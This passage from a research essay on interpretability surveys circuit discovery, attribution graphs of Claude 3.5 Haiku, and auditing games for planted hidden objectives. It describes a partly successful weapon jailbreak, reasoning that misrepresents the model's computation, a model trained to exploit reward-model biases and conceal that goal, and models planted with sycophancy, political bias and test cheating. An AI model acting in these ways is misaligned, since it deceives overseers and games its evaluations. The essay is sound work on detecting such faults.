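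The essay describes the work as an intensive effort lasting months, and Lieberum and colleagues call manual identification "very labor intensive". They explained the last stage of one narrow skill, had only preliminary evidence about the components feeding into it, and left out how the model determines the correct answer. The study shows that people can find important components in a large model with existing tools, but that it is much harder to say what those components compute, since the researchers could not predict how the heads would handle labels such as 1, 2, C, D.

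### Could a search find a circuit anywhere?

Casper had a more basic worry about circuits, that finding a subnetwork that performs a task may be no more than a way of compressing a network. He drew this conclusion from *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019), which reports that a large image network with random weights contains a smaller network that classifies photographs as well as a trained one. The researchers found the smaller network by searching for which weights to keep, without adjusting any. Casper asked whether compression could explain the indirect-object result.

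The direct control is to run the same circuit search on a copy of the model with random weights. If the search finds an equally small circuit that does the task equally well, finding one in the trained model is no evidence of a mechanism. Researchers would have to compare the circuits' task scores rather than their faithfulness, because faithfulness divides a circuit's performance by the whole model's, which is close to zero in a random network.

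For the indirect-object circuit, Casper's worry is weaker than it sounds. The search in the random image network could keep or drop each of millions of individual weights, so it had far more freedom to fit the task than Wang and colleagues, who kept or dropped whole heads. They also tested what the heads do separately from the final score, by comparing the name movers with an average head and by giving the repetition detectors random sequences of tokens. There is no reason to expect a subnetwork that worked by luck to pass those tests. The worry is stronger for automated methods that search for the subset of connections with the best score.

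### What automation has changed

Tracing a circuit involves finding the components and then explaining what they do. Researchers have had more success automating the first step. ACDC (2023) works backwards from a model's output, knocking out each connection and discarding those that have little effect. Edge attribution patching (EAP) is faster because it estimates all the effects from gradients, much as Marks and colleagues did for SAE features. A refinement, EAP-IG, averages the gradients over several points.

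By 2026 such tools were routine. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) applied EAP-IG to three open models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, looking for the smallest circuit with at least 85% faithfulness. *MechRL* (2026) trained a single program to prune GPT-2 small for twelve behaviours, and the program then found a faithful circuit for a behaviour outside its training set. But *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit with six discovery methods, still used GPT-2 small to validate them, partly because all six ran comfortably only at that scale.

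The searches are fast, but flaws in the scores they optimise affect the circuits they find. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) used EAP to find indirect-object circuits on one type of sentence and scored them on that type and others. No circuit with 5% of the model's connections scored above 0.42 on any type, where 1 would match the whole model. Circuits found on sentences with three people scored −0.85 on those same sentences. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared pairs of circuits of equal size from the same method. In 13% to 24% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score did worse on new data. Researchers who pick the circuit with the best score will therefore sometimes discard a better one.

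Language model agents now try to explain circuits too. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 the components of six published circuits and let it run its own patching experiments. Its explanations came reasonably close to the published ones, but it did no better than the same model reading a fixed set of results once. When the researchers asked Claude about the indirect-object circuit without giving it any experimental results, it listed the heads and their jobs from memory. Scrambling the experimental results hurt the agent's accuracy, but only when the results were mostly noise.

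Where the agent disagreed with published work, the evidence sometimes favoured the agent. Researchers had labelled one head in another model as drawing on the previous token, but on 150 ordinary texts the previous token was its main source only 42% of the time. Haklay and colleagues also scored the groupings of heads without using human labels. They swapped the weights of two heads and measured how much the model's predictions changed, since heads with the same job should be interchangeable. On the indirect-object circuit, random groupings scored −0.28, the agent's averaged 0.03 and the human experts' scored 0.21, so the experts' groupings did, to some extent, reflect which heads do similar jobs in the model.

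*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) avoided the memory problem by using 84 small networks built to contain known circuits. The best agents correctly sorted 79% of components into five broad roles and identified 83% of the tasks, but their detailed descriptions scored at most 0.59 out of 1. On a circuit for adding three numbers in Llama 3 8B, Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained 8 of 10 components correctly. The agents usually started with sensible guesses but went wrong when testing them. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests, but barely half of its code ran without errors.

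These agents are real progress towards the automation Casper had called for. But in both studies, researchers had already located the circuit and chosen a simple task. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) notes that most successful explanations still come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs, and that the mechanisms behind AI agents' failures in realistic environments remain largely unknown.

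## Attribution graphs of production models and their safety claims

In March 2025 Anthropic published a method that draws an attribution graph from a single prompt. The graph shows which features influenced one another and the model's next token. Tracing a circuit by hand requires choosing a task, writing many similar prompts and testing components one by one. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains Anthropic's method and tests it mostly on a small 18-layer model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) uses it to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. Four of its case studies bear directly on safety. They cover made-up answers, a jailbreak, written reasoning that misrepresents how the model reached its answer, and a model trained to have a hidden goal.

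### Building the graph

An SAE describes an activation, but not the computation that turns one activation into the next. A transcoder is a similar network that imitates an MLP. It receives the MLP's input and predicts its output, using only a few features at a time. Anthropic trained a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), in which a feature reads the activation at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs at that layer and every later one. If $a^{k}$ lists the feature strengths at layer $k$, and $W^{k\to\ell}$ holds the directions those features write to layer $\ell$, the predicted MLP output is

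$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W^{k\to\ell}\, a^{k}$$

As with an SAE, training penalises both bad predictions and active features. The largest CLT for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

Putting the CLT in place of the MLPs gives a replacement model, which is a rough copy of the original. For the 18-layer model, the best copy chose the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts, a set that left out very easy cases. The CLT's reconstruction error was about 11.5% for that model and 21.7% for Haiku. The researchers therefore build a closer copy for each prompt:

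1. They run the original model on the prompt and record its activations.
2. Wherever the CLT's prediction differs from the real MLP output, they add an error node that makes up the difference.
3. They freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, at their recorded values. They also freeze the factors that rescale activations between layers.

The corrected copy gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. This is not evidence that the features explain the output, because the error nodes make up for whatever the features miss, however much that is.

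With those steps frozen, the influence of a source $s$ on a target $t$ is a simple product:

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s\to t}$ is the connection weight, summed over every direct path from source to target, including paths through the frozen attention heads. A feature's total input is the sum of its incoming edges.

### A small graph with invented numbers

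Haiku correctly completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In its attribution graph, Lindsey and colleagues found a two-step route from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and a direct link from Dallas to Austin. The table shows a much smaller graph of this kind, with invented numbers.

| Source | Target | Source activation | Connection weight | Edge weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
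| "Dallas" | "Texas" | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Error node | "Texas" | – | – | 0.4 |
| "Capital" | "Say a capital" | 3 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Error node | "Say a capital" | – | – | 0.2 |
| "Texas" | Austin (output) | 2.4 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| "Say a capital" | Austin (output) | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| "Dallas" | Austin (output) | 4 | 0.15 | 0.6 |

The "Texas" feature receives 2.0 + 0.4 = 2.4. A feature's activation equals its input once the input exceeds a threshold, so the activation of "Texas" is also 2.4. Austin's score is 2.4 + 1.0 + 0.6 = 4.0.

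A real graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so the researchers prune it. They divide each edge's weight by the total weight arriving at its target, multiply these shares along every path to the output, and keep the nodes with the most influence. "Dallas" supplies 15% of Austin's score directly (0.6 out of 4.0) and another 50% through "Texas", which accounts for 60% of the score and gets five-sixths of its own input from "Dallas". "Capital" accounts for 22.5%, and the remaining 12.5% comes from error nodes, which nobody can interpret. In practice, pruning removes about 90% of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explanation. The graph may still have hundreds of nodes, so the researchers group features with related meanings by hand.

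The graph describes the copy, so its predictions need testing on the original model. In the example, turning off "Dallas" should lower "Texas" from 2.4 to 0.4, leave "say a capital" at 2.0, and lower Austin's score from 4.0 to 1.4. If Austin's score in the original model fell by only 0.6, the route through Texas would be an artefact of the copy. In the real experiment, suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and barely affected the "say a capital" features. Haiku then named other state capitals. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

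Ameisen and colleagues also tested the graphs more broadly and found that the influence shown between pairs of features correlated at 0.72 with the measured effect of removing one feature on the other. The copy and the original responded similarly one layer after a change, but their differences grew quickly over later layers.

The case studies used coarser tests. Lindsey and colleagues usually changed whole groups of features, often multiplying their natural strength by a negative number, and tried several layers before reporting the one with the largest effect. Selecting results this way can make a mechanism look stronger than it is. Some agreement with the graph is also automatic, because the procedure holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, which forces direct effects before that layer to match. As a useful safeguard, they chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects,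 and they treat changes in the model's output as the most important evidence.

### Made-up answers about familiar names

When someone asks Haiku which sport Michael Jordan plays, it answers "Basketball", but when asked the same about Michael Batkin, it says that it can't find a record of him. Lindsey and colleagues claim that a group of "can't answer" features is active by default whenever Haiku responds to a user. Features for well-known people and answerable questions suppress this group, so Haiku answers. An obscure name doesn't activate those features, so the "can't answer" group stays active and Haiku doesn't answer.

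To test this, the researchers activated the "known answer" features on the Batkin question. Haiku then named a seemingly random sport, such as chess. Suppressing the same features on the Jordan question sometimes produced words that suggest uncertainty. But activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Haiku decline the Jordan question, and the interventions had to be quite strong compared with the features' normal activity. The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

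They then applied the explanation to an error Haiku made without intervention. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous one that he did not write. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because Haiku recognised his name, although it didn't have the answer. Suppressing these features strongly enough made Haiku decline to answer. This plausibly explains why models invent facts about people they have some information on, but the intervention is not yet a fix, because it also disturbed a correct answer to the Jordan question.

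Ferrando and colleagues had already made part of this finding with SAEs, a simpler tool. They found features for known and unknown entities and showed that these features affect whether a model treats a question as answerable. The graphs added the connections between such features. Lindsey and colleagues did not compare their intervention with an instruction to admit ignorance, or with a probe that flags unfamiliar names, so the case study doesn't show whether a developer needs the circuit to reduce made-up answers.

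### Why a jailbreak worked

The jailbreak disguised a request for instructions to make a weapon, and it only partly worked. Haiku named the weapon and wrote a sentence of instructions before refusing to continue. A reader might conclude from the output alone that Haiku had worked out what the request meant but failed to treat it as harmful.

The graph suggested that Haiku had put together the weapon's name from separate pieces without combining them into a single concept before it wrote the word. Even then, it did not connect the weapon with the request for instructions until it had restated the request in its answer. By then it had started a sentence, and it tended to finish a sentence before changing course.

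The researchers tested this by activating a feature for making the weapon as soon as Haiku had named the weapon. Setting the feature to ten times the strength it later reached could make Haiku refuse immediately. Activating features that merely represented the weapon raised the chance of refusal to no more than 6%. The graph also led the researchers to predict that a prompt postponing the end of the sentence would postpone the refusal, and such a prompt did make the jailbreak somewhat more effective.

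The researchers also found supporting evidence with a simpler method. They looked at the probability of each alternative word as Haiku wrote its answer, and found that once it had begun listing ingredients, it almost always continued to the end of the clause or sentence. These probabilities alone could not have shown that the weapon and the request for instructions remained separate inside the model.

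The graph also missed part of the mechanism. When the researchers turned off the features that mark a new sentence and kept the attention patterns frozen, Haiku still refused, in different words. When they let the attention patterns change, it kept complying. The refusal therefore depended partly on attention patterns, and the method doesn't trace how those arise.

### Reasoning that Claude wrote but did not use

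Language models often write out steps before giving an answer, and companies hope to monitor this reasoning for signs of trouble. Lindsey and colleagues compared three cases using attribution graphs. In one, Haiku had to find the square root of 0.64, and the graph showed that it took the square root of 64, as its written steps stated. In another, it had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly. It claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have, and the graph showed no sign of a calculation. The researchers noted that the graph is incomplete and could have missed a calculation.

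In the third case, Haiku had to multiply the same cosine by 5, and the user suggested that the answer was 4. Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8, as though it had calculated it, but the graph showed it dividing 4 by 5. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved the answer away from 0.8, which is causal evidence that Haiku worked backward from the user's suggestion.

The researchers also changed the user's suggested answer. In the cosine problem, Haiku's reasoning always ended at the new suggestion, while in the square-root problem it always found the right answer. This test doesn't require seeing inside the model, and it is enough to show that the written reasoning depended on the hint. The graph adds the intermediate step, the division by 5. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that the examples were somewhat artificial and that they had a clear guess about the result beforehand.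 The graph doesn't explain why Haiku used the hint at all, again because it leaves out how attention patterns form.

### A model with a planted goal

Marks and other researchers had trained the remaining model, which wasn't a commercial product, to exploit the biases of reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. They described a list of these biases in fictional documents and trained the model to exploit only some of them. It learned to exploit even the ones it had never practised, such as a supposed preference for poems with an extra verse about the poem itself. They also trained it to hide that exploiting these biases was its motive.

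Lindsey and colleagues trained a CLT with 10 million features on this model and found a feature for the fictional biases. The feature was active on all 100 short messages formatted as a conversation with an assistant, but on only one of them without the formatting. They concluded that training had tied the idea of pleasing reward models to the model's role as an assistant.

| Behaviour | Normal model | Bias features suppressed |
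|---|---|---|
| Adds a verse about the poem | About 48% | About 12% |
| Mentions calling the emergency services after a question about law schools | 42% | 6% |
| Urges the user to vote after the same question | 56% | 0% |

The last two rows use 50 sampled answers each. The results were more mixed in a recipe example, where the model had learned to recommend chocolate for almost any dish. In the graph, most of this tendency bypassed the bias features, although suppressing those features still changed the model's answer from chocolate to vegetables.

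This is the strongest intervention evidence of the four, because one group of features affected several behaviours that have little else in common. But the researchers already knew the goal and could use the documents describing it to recognise the feature. Observing that the feature was active in every conversation also required only the transcoder, not a graph. A commenter on *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's announcement post, wanted more outside validation of the method, such as a hard auditing game in which investigators have to find a goal they haven't been told about.

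### How much the method misses

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published successes, which they call "undoubtedly a biased sample". They did not register their hypotheses beforehand or run a blind comparison of the graphs with simpler methods, although in their subjective view the graphs revealed mechanisms they wouldn't have guessed.

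Reconstruction error can hide the entire mechanism. In one prompt, a user disguised a request for malware with odd capitalisation, and Haiku refused. Almost every node on the disguised words was an error node, so the researchers could not trace why it refused. This is worrying for safety because attackers choose unusual inputs, and a transcoder is likely to do worst on text unlike its training data.

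Attribution graphs fail in a different way because they hold attention fixed. When Haiku was asked to choose the year the Second World War ended from three options, it picked the right letter. The graph showed that a feature marking the correct option led to that letter, but not how Haiku decided that the option was correct. Manual patching in Chinchilla had at least located the heads that copy the answer's letter. The graphs also show only active features, so in the study of made-up answers, the researchers had to compare similar prompts to find that the *absence* of the "can't answer" features mattered.

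Feature labels are less reliable than they look in the diagrams. Ameisen and colleagues studied two-digit addition, where they could check every feature on all 10,000 possible sums, and found that they had mislabelled several features when they relied on example texts alone. One feature seemed to stand for sums ending in 5 but actually detected a 6 added to a 9. Nobody can list every possible harmful request, so similar mistakes about refusal features would be much harder to catch.

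For these reasons, Lindsey and colleagues warn against exaggerating the method's readiness for safety audits. They think there is a very significant chance that it would miss the important computation, and that a clean result should change people's confidence in a model only modestly. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous tendency, and an audit would catch it a quarter of the time. A clean audit would lower that chance only to about 7.7%. The quarter is illustrative, since the share of prompts that yield insight is not a detection rate.

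The case for the method rests more on speed. Lindsey and colleagues report that a trained person can often spot the key mechanism in under ten minutes and get the overall picture in one or two hours when the method works, although checking takes longer. Training the CLT takes a lot of compute, but the same CLT can then be used on any number of prompts. This is much faster than months of patching for one task, and it suits generating hypotheses better than certifying a model.

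### Open tools and follow-up studies

Soon after Amodei's April 2025 essay, Anthropic released *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library developed by two participants in its fellowship programme, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski. It computes attribution graphs, displays them in a browser, and lets researchers change features and see what the model does. *Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes how the library was connected to Neuronpedia so that people can explore graphs without running the code themselves. *CLT-Forge* (2026) presents a separate library for training the transcoders at scale. It cites Goodfire's replication of circuit tracing on a simple, already understood mechanism and a study that extends the graphs to attention.

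Most of the follow-up work examines how models compute rather than whether they are safe. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) uses the graphs to study how models handle several languages, and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses them to study a model that processes both images and text. In the vision study, human experts still derive the final circuit from each graph. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) tries to reduce this work by grouping the features automatically. Ameisen and colleagues had found no automatic grouping that covered all the cases they needed.

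Lindsey and colleagues reported that Haiku often activates features for a rhyming word before it starts writing the line that will end with it, though they found such features in only about half of the poems they examined. Hanna and Ameisen later studied this kind of planning with transcoder graphs in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), and set two conditions for saying that a model plans a word. The model must represent the word before writing it, and that representation must causally affect what it writes. These conditions make the planning claim easier to disprove, because researchers can use them to find that a model does not plan, which they can't do with selected examples.

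### Graphs as detectors and repair tools

In all four safety case studies, the researchers knew about the problem before they drew a graph. They knew that the model had invented a paper or complied with a jailbreak, they had constructed the misleading hint, and they were told about the planted goal. The graphs explained these faults and predicted how some of them would change, but they did not reveal a fault that behavioural testing had missed. Later researchers have tried to use graphs to detect faults.

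Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, trained a classifier to spot wrong steps in a model's written reasoning. They replaced the MLPs of Llama 3.1 8B with transcoders and drew an attribution graph for each step. They trained the classifier on numerical summaries of these graphs, such as how many features were active and how strongly. The table compares the classifier's AUROC with that of simpler methods.

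| Type of problem | Graph classifier | Best simpler method | Linear probe | Correct steps flagged when the graph classifier catches 95% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic expressions | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 79% |
| Arithmetic expressions | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.54 | 37% |
| School maths problems in words | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 80% |

The classifier outperformed every method it was compared with, including linear probes, which barely did better than guessing. This is a rare clear win over probes for a tool that depends on learned features. But the comparison left out a language model judging the reasoning. For the word problems, the researchers had used a larger Llama model as such a judge to label the steps, and then reviewed many of the labels by hand. In the other two tasks, a simple program can check every step. The classifier also transferred poorly, scoring 0.57 when trained on arithmetic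 and tested on word problems, below the best simpler method. Zhao and colleagues say that the classifier requires too much computation for practical use and present it as a scientific instrument.

The pattern of connections contributed less than the title implies. Removing the measures of the graph's shape lowered the arithmetic score only from 0.92 to 0.91, while removing the statistics on individual features' activity and influence lowered it to 0.88.

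Zhao and colleagues also used their graphs to correct two mistakes. In one, the model had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7) and multiplied by 7 too early. The classifier flagged the step, and the graph led the researchers to a highly active feature associated with multiplication. When they set that feature to zero, the model added first and got the right answer, 147. They corrected the other mistake by strengthening a feature that was not active enough. Both corrections worked, but there are only two, and asking the model to check its work might have fixed the mistakes as well.

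*DifFRACT* (2026) tried to override image generators' tendency to draw certain objects in an expected colour. Choosing features from an attribution graph worked more often, and destroyed the object less often, than the simpler method of choosing features that were active at the same time. On one generator, however, the graph-based method still destroyed a third of the objects.

The closest test of a safety use tries to detect reasoning that doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. In *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) traced graphs for a few informative words in each sentence of the reasoning. They compared the sequence of graphs with a representation of the written steps, and treated a large mismatch as a sign of unfaithful reasoning. On four sets of questions with human labels, they report F1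 scores 1.4 to 4.2 points above the best of the rival methods, which included a language model acting as judge.

These margins are fragile. The method scores 72.8% on algebra and 79.7% on biology in the paper's main results, but 79.7% and 72.2% in its ablation table. If the ablation table is right, the method loses on biology to a rival that scored 76.2%. Shen and colleagues adapted Zhao and colleagues' classifier as a baseline, but it ran out of memory on two of the four sets. On the other two, its F1 scores were lower than the language model judge's (66.7% against 67.3%, and 62.8% against 70.3%).

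The labels also limit the test. People assigned them from visible signs of unfaithfulness, such as steps that seemed to justify an answer chosen in advance, and a language model reading the same text has much of the same evidence. An auditor would need a graph most when the written reasoning looks sound but differs from the computation behind it, and labels like these are likely to mark such reasoning as faithful.

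## Finding a hidden behaviour planted in a model

In an auditing game, some researchers deliberately train a fault into a model, and others who don't know what it is try to find it. These games are the fairest test of interpretability tools so far. The organisers know the right answer because they planted it, and the investigators can use any method they have access to, so an SAE has to compete with simply asking the model questions. Casper's team also knew the right answers when they hid Trojans in an image classifier, but participants in that study chose the trigger from eight options, whereas auditors have no list to choose from.

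Interpretability should also be better suited to auditing than to detection or steering, because auditors need unexpected explanations. Nanda thinks SAEs are good at suggesting these (*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*).

### A goal taught through invented research

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran such a game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that tries to please reward models, the same model whose planted goal Lindsey and colleagues examined with attribution graphs.

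The invented documents that taught Haiku about reward models covered 52 biases, including a liking for chocolate in recipes and a dislike of answers that tell people to see a doctor. A language model wrote the documents as articles, paper abstracts and company memos, and many of them cited an invented Oxford study. The researchers then trained Haiku to exploit 47 of the biases, but not the other five.

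Besides exploiting the five biases it had never been trained to exploit, the model sometimes acted on a new one. When the prompt included a news article about the new bias, the model sometimes followed that bias while answering a question about a different article. It did so more often for biases of reward models than for biases of mathematicians or academic reviewers, so it wasn't simply following whatever was in the prompt. A version trained without the invented documents did this much less.

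To make the model hide its goal, the researchers added an invented bias against admitting the goal and trained the model on prompts designed to extract it.

### Four teams with different access

Three teams received samples of the model's training data and the model's weights, which let them read its activations. The largest sample had 4.5 million sequences of text, about 450 of them from the invented documents. The fourth team, made up of researchers from outside Anthropic, could only send the model messages through an API. The organisers asked the teams to explain an odd behaviour, such as ending poems with a verse about the poem itself, and to list other behaviours with the same cause. For its report to count as correct, a team had to attribute the behaviour to biases in reward models and identify more than 90% of those biases.

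| Team | Tools it could use | What led it to the answer | Researcher-hours to the breakthrough |
|---|---|---|---|
| An early solver | Weights, training data, SAEs | An SAE feature for reward-model biases | 1.5 |
| The other SAE users | Weights, training data, SAEs | SAE features and prefilling | 31 |
| Researchers without SAEs | Weights, training data | Prefilling, with a keyword search to follow | 10 |
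| Outside researchers | Messages only | Never found the goal | More than 70 |

The researchers without SAEs used prefilling, which means writing the first words of the model's reply and letting it continue. They began replies with what looked like a private note, "I should remember not to mention", and sampled hundreds of continuations, some of which mentioned reward models and the Oxford study. The team was about to search the training data for those words when a different search happened to turn up an invented document, because the language model that wrote the documents kept reusing the name Carlos Mendoza. The team had the weights but never examined the model's internals.

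The early solver ran the model on the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and inspected the SAE features it activated. A feature for reward-model biases was almost 200 places down the list, and the texts that activated it most strongly were the invented documents. The other SAE users started from a feature that was active when the model abruptly changed the subject, for instance to recommend a film. Similar features led them to some training examples in which the organisers had accidentally left tags marking hidden notes. They prefilled the model's responses with the tag, collected more odd behaviours and listed them in a prompt. A feature for the biases was the eighth most active on that prompt.

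The table makes SAEs look faster than they were in the game. The organisers had planned a single SAE team, but one member in New York found the documents before most of the others, who were in California, had woken up. The organisers then separated that member and anyone who had seen the solution from the rest of the team. The remaining SAE users needed about three times as many researcher-hours as the team without SAEs. A single game with four unequal teams isn't enough to rank the tools by hours, and Marks and colleagues don't claim that it is.

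### Reading the model or searching its data

Marks and colleagues at first thought the SAE had extracted knowledge that the model was hiding. They then tried semantic search, which ranks documents by how close their meaning is to a query. They used the solver's sentence as the query and a small open-source model to compare meanings, and an invented document ranked 20th. The search didn't use the audited model, so its success can't have come from that model's hidden knowledge. The SAE feature may likewise have matched a sentence about a misbehaving AI to documents about misbehaving AIs.

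SAEs did better when the search began from an example of the behaviour. If the model puts chocolate in an omelette, a search for similar text returns other recipes, but the SAE features active while the model writes the recipe include one for reward-model biases. Changing such features also affected whether the model showed the behaviours, though sometimes in the opposite direction to what the researchers expected. They ran these tests after the game, when they already knew the answer, so a blind auditor might not have thought of them.

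All three successful teams won by finding the invented documents, and the SAEs depended on those documents too. The SAEs' training text included them, which let the SAEs learn a feature for the biases. Auditors could then tell what the feature meant because the documents were its strongest examples. In the comments on *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, the forum post about the game, one reader suspected that much of this would fail if a model picked up its hidden behaviour during reinforcement learning instead. The researchers acknowledged that it was plausibly quite important for all their techniques that the training data discussed the goal openly.

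### Fifty-six models and a tireless auditor

Human teams can play each auditing game only once, since afterwards they know the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced them with an AI agent that starts afresh each time. The researchers planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, including flattering the user, quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

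They planted each behaviour in two ways. One was to train the model on 40,000 documents describing it behaving that way, much as Marks and colleagues had done. The other was to train it on 3,000 conversations in which it behaves that way, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods. The milder method trained the model on conversations from which they had removed the confessions. The stricter one, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), also penalised the original confessions. Combining the 14 behaviours with the two ways of planting them and the two ways of hiding them gave 56 models.

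The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and set its instructions, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to name ten possible hidden behaviours, and it succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each tool.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
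| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| None (chat only) | 35.5% |
| The same three black-box tools without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the auditor drops the chat format and has the model continue raw text. In user sampling, it has the model write the user's next message. These tools can work because the training against confession covers mainly what the model writes as an assistant. With scaffolding, a second language model writes many varied prompts, runs them all and returns the results. Without scaffolding, the same tools were no better than plain chat. The second model's work doesn't count towards the auditor's 25,000 tokens, so the scaffolded tools also used more computation.

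Sheshadri and colleagues tested five white-box tools: a steering vector for honesty, a steering vector derived from prompts that draw out confessions, an SAE, the logit lens, and activation oracles. The logit lens converts an activation from the middle of the network directly into predicted words, and activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about activations. SAEs and the logit lens gave little benefit on any type of model. The averages for all five tools varied greatly with how the model was trained.

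| How researchers planted the behaviour | How they trained against confession | Effect of white-box tools on success |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | Rose from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Conversations | Milder | Almost none (about 34% either way) |
| Documents | Stricter | Fell by 3.5 points |
| Conversations | Stricter | Fell by 3.8 points |

White-box tools therefore helped only on models that had learned about their behaviour from documents and had received the milder training against confession. Scaffolded text completion did far better on those models, at 86.6%. On models that had learned from conversations and received the stricter training, no tool of any kind improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

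The best case for SAEs in the benchmark is a model that argues against AI regulation when someone discusses a specific law. With chat alone, the auditor identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs. With the SAE it succeeded in 8, because features for AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. It succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and 15 with scaffolded text completion. The researchers had developed their tools on 12 models including this one, so these results may overstate how well all the tools work.

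### Why useful evidence did not help the auditor

Some tools produced evidence pointing to the planted behaviour but still didn't help the auditing agent find it. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and trace it to three causes. One is that the agent underuses its tools. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never called it. When it had prefilling, it often supplied opening words that the audited model would probably have written anyway.

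Noise is another cause. A model under honesty steering often admits to misbehaviour that it doesn't show, and the auditor investigates the false confession instead of exploring further. Petri's summaries had a similar effect. The auditor probed the model about a third as often with them as with chat alone, and in half of these runs it spent probes on ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, that were not the planted behaviour.

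The remaining cause is that thinking of a hypothesis is harder than recognising evidence for it. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The SAE gave a good clue, finding features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. The auditor also misread black-box evidence. Petri's summaries directly described one model as growing steadily more enthusiastic during a conversation, and the auditor mistook this for flattery.

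The gap counts against these tools in their current form, because a company needs audits that succeed. It is weaker evidence about what the activations contain, since a stronger auditor than Haiku 4.5 might make better use of the same clues. Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as agents improve. They had to filter the SAE and oracle output in several stages before the agent could use it.

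### Turning activations into sentences

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) tries to remove the work of interpreting features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a pair of language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser $V$ receives an activation $x$ and writes a short explanation $z$. The reconstructor $R$ reads only the explanation and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises the average error of the round trip:

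$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\ \mathbb{E}_{z \sim V(x)}\ \lVert x - R(z) \rVert^2$$

An SAE is trained on a similar reconstruction error but has to express an activation through a fixed dictionary of features, while an NLA can use any words it likes. Training goes as follows:

1. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and guesses what a language model would attend to at the point where each snippet ends. The verbaliser learns to produce these guesses from the matching activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the guesses.
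2. The researchers collect new activations, and the verbaliser writes several explanations of each one.
3. The reconstructor rebuilds the activation from each explanation and adjusts its weights to reduce the error, which is ordinary supervised training.
4. The verbaliser is rewarded for explanations that led to a small error. This step needs reinforcement learning, because no gradient can pass back through a choice of words.
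5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat many times.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the share of variation explained,

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_x\,\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

which is 0 if the reconstructor always returns the average activation $\bar{x}$ and 1 if it is perfect. The score was typically 0.3–0.4 after the first step and 0.6–0.8 at the end.

The loss doesn't require an explanation to be true, or even readable. In early experiments that skipped the first step, some verbalisers began producing garbled text while their scores went up. The finished versions don't seem to pass on information in a hidden code, because paraphrasing an explanation or translating it into French barely lowered the score.

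### The auditing game again, without the documents

The most important test uses the reward-pleasing Haiku from the 2025 game. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an NLA and an SAE on general text that contained none of the invented documents. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it didn't know about the original game. To win, the auditor had to establish in its report that the model's odd behaviour exploited known biases of reward models.

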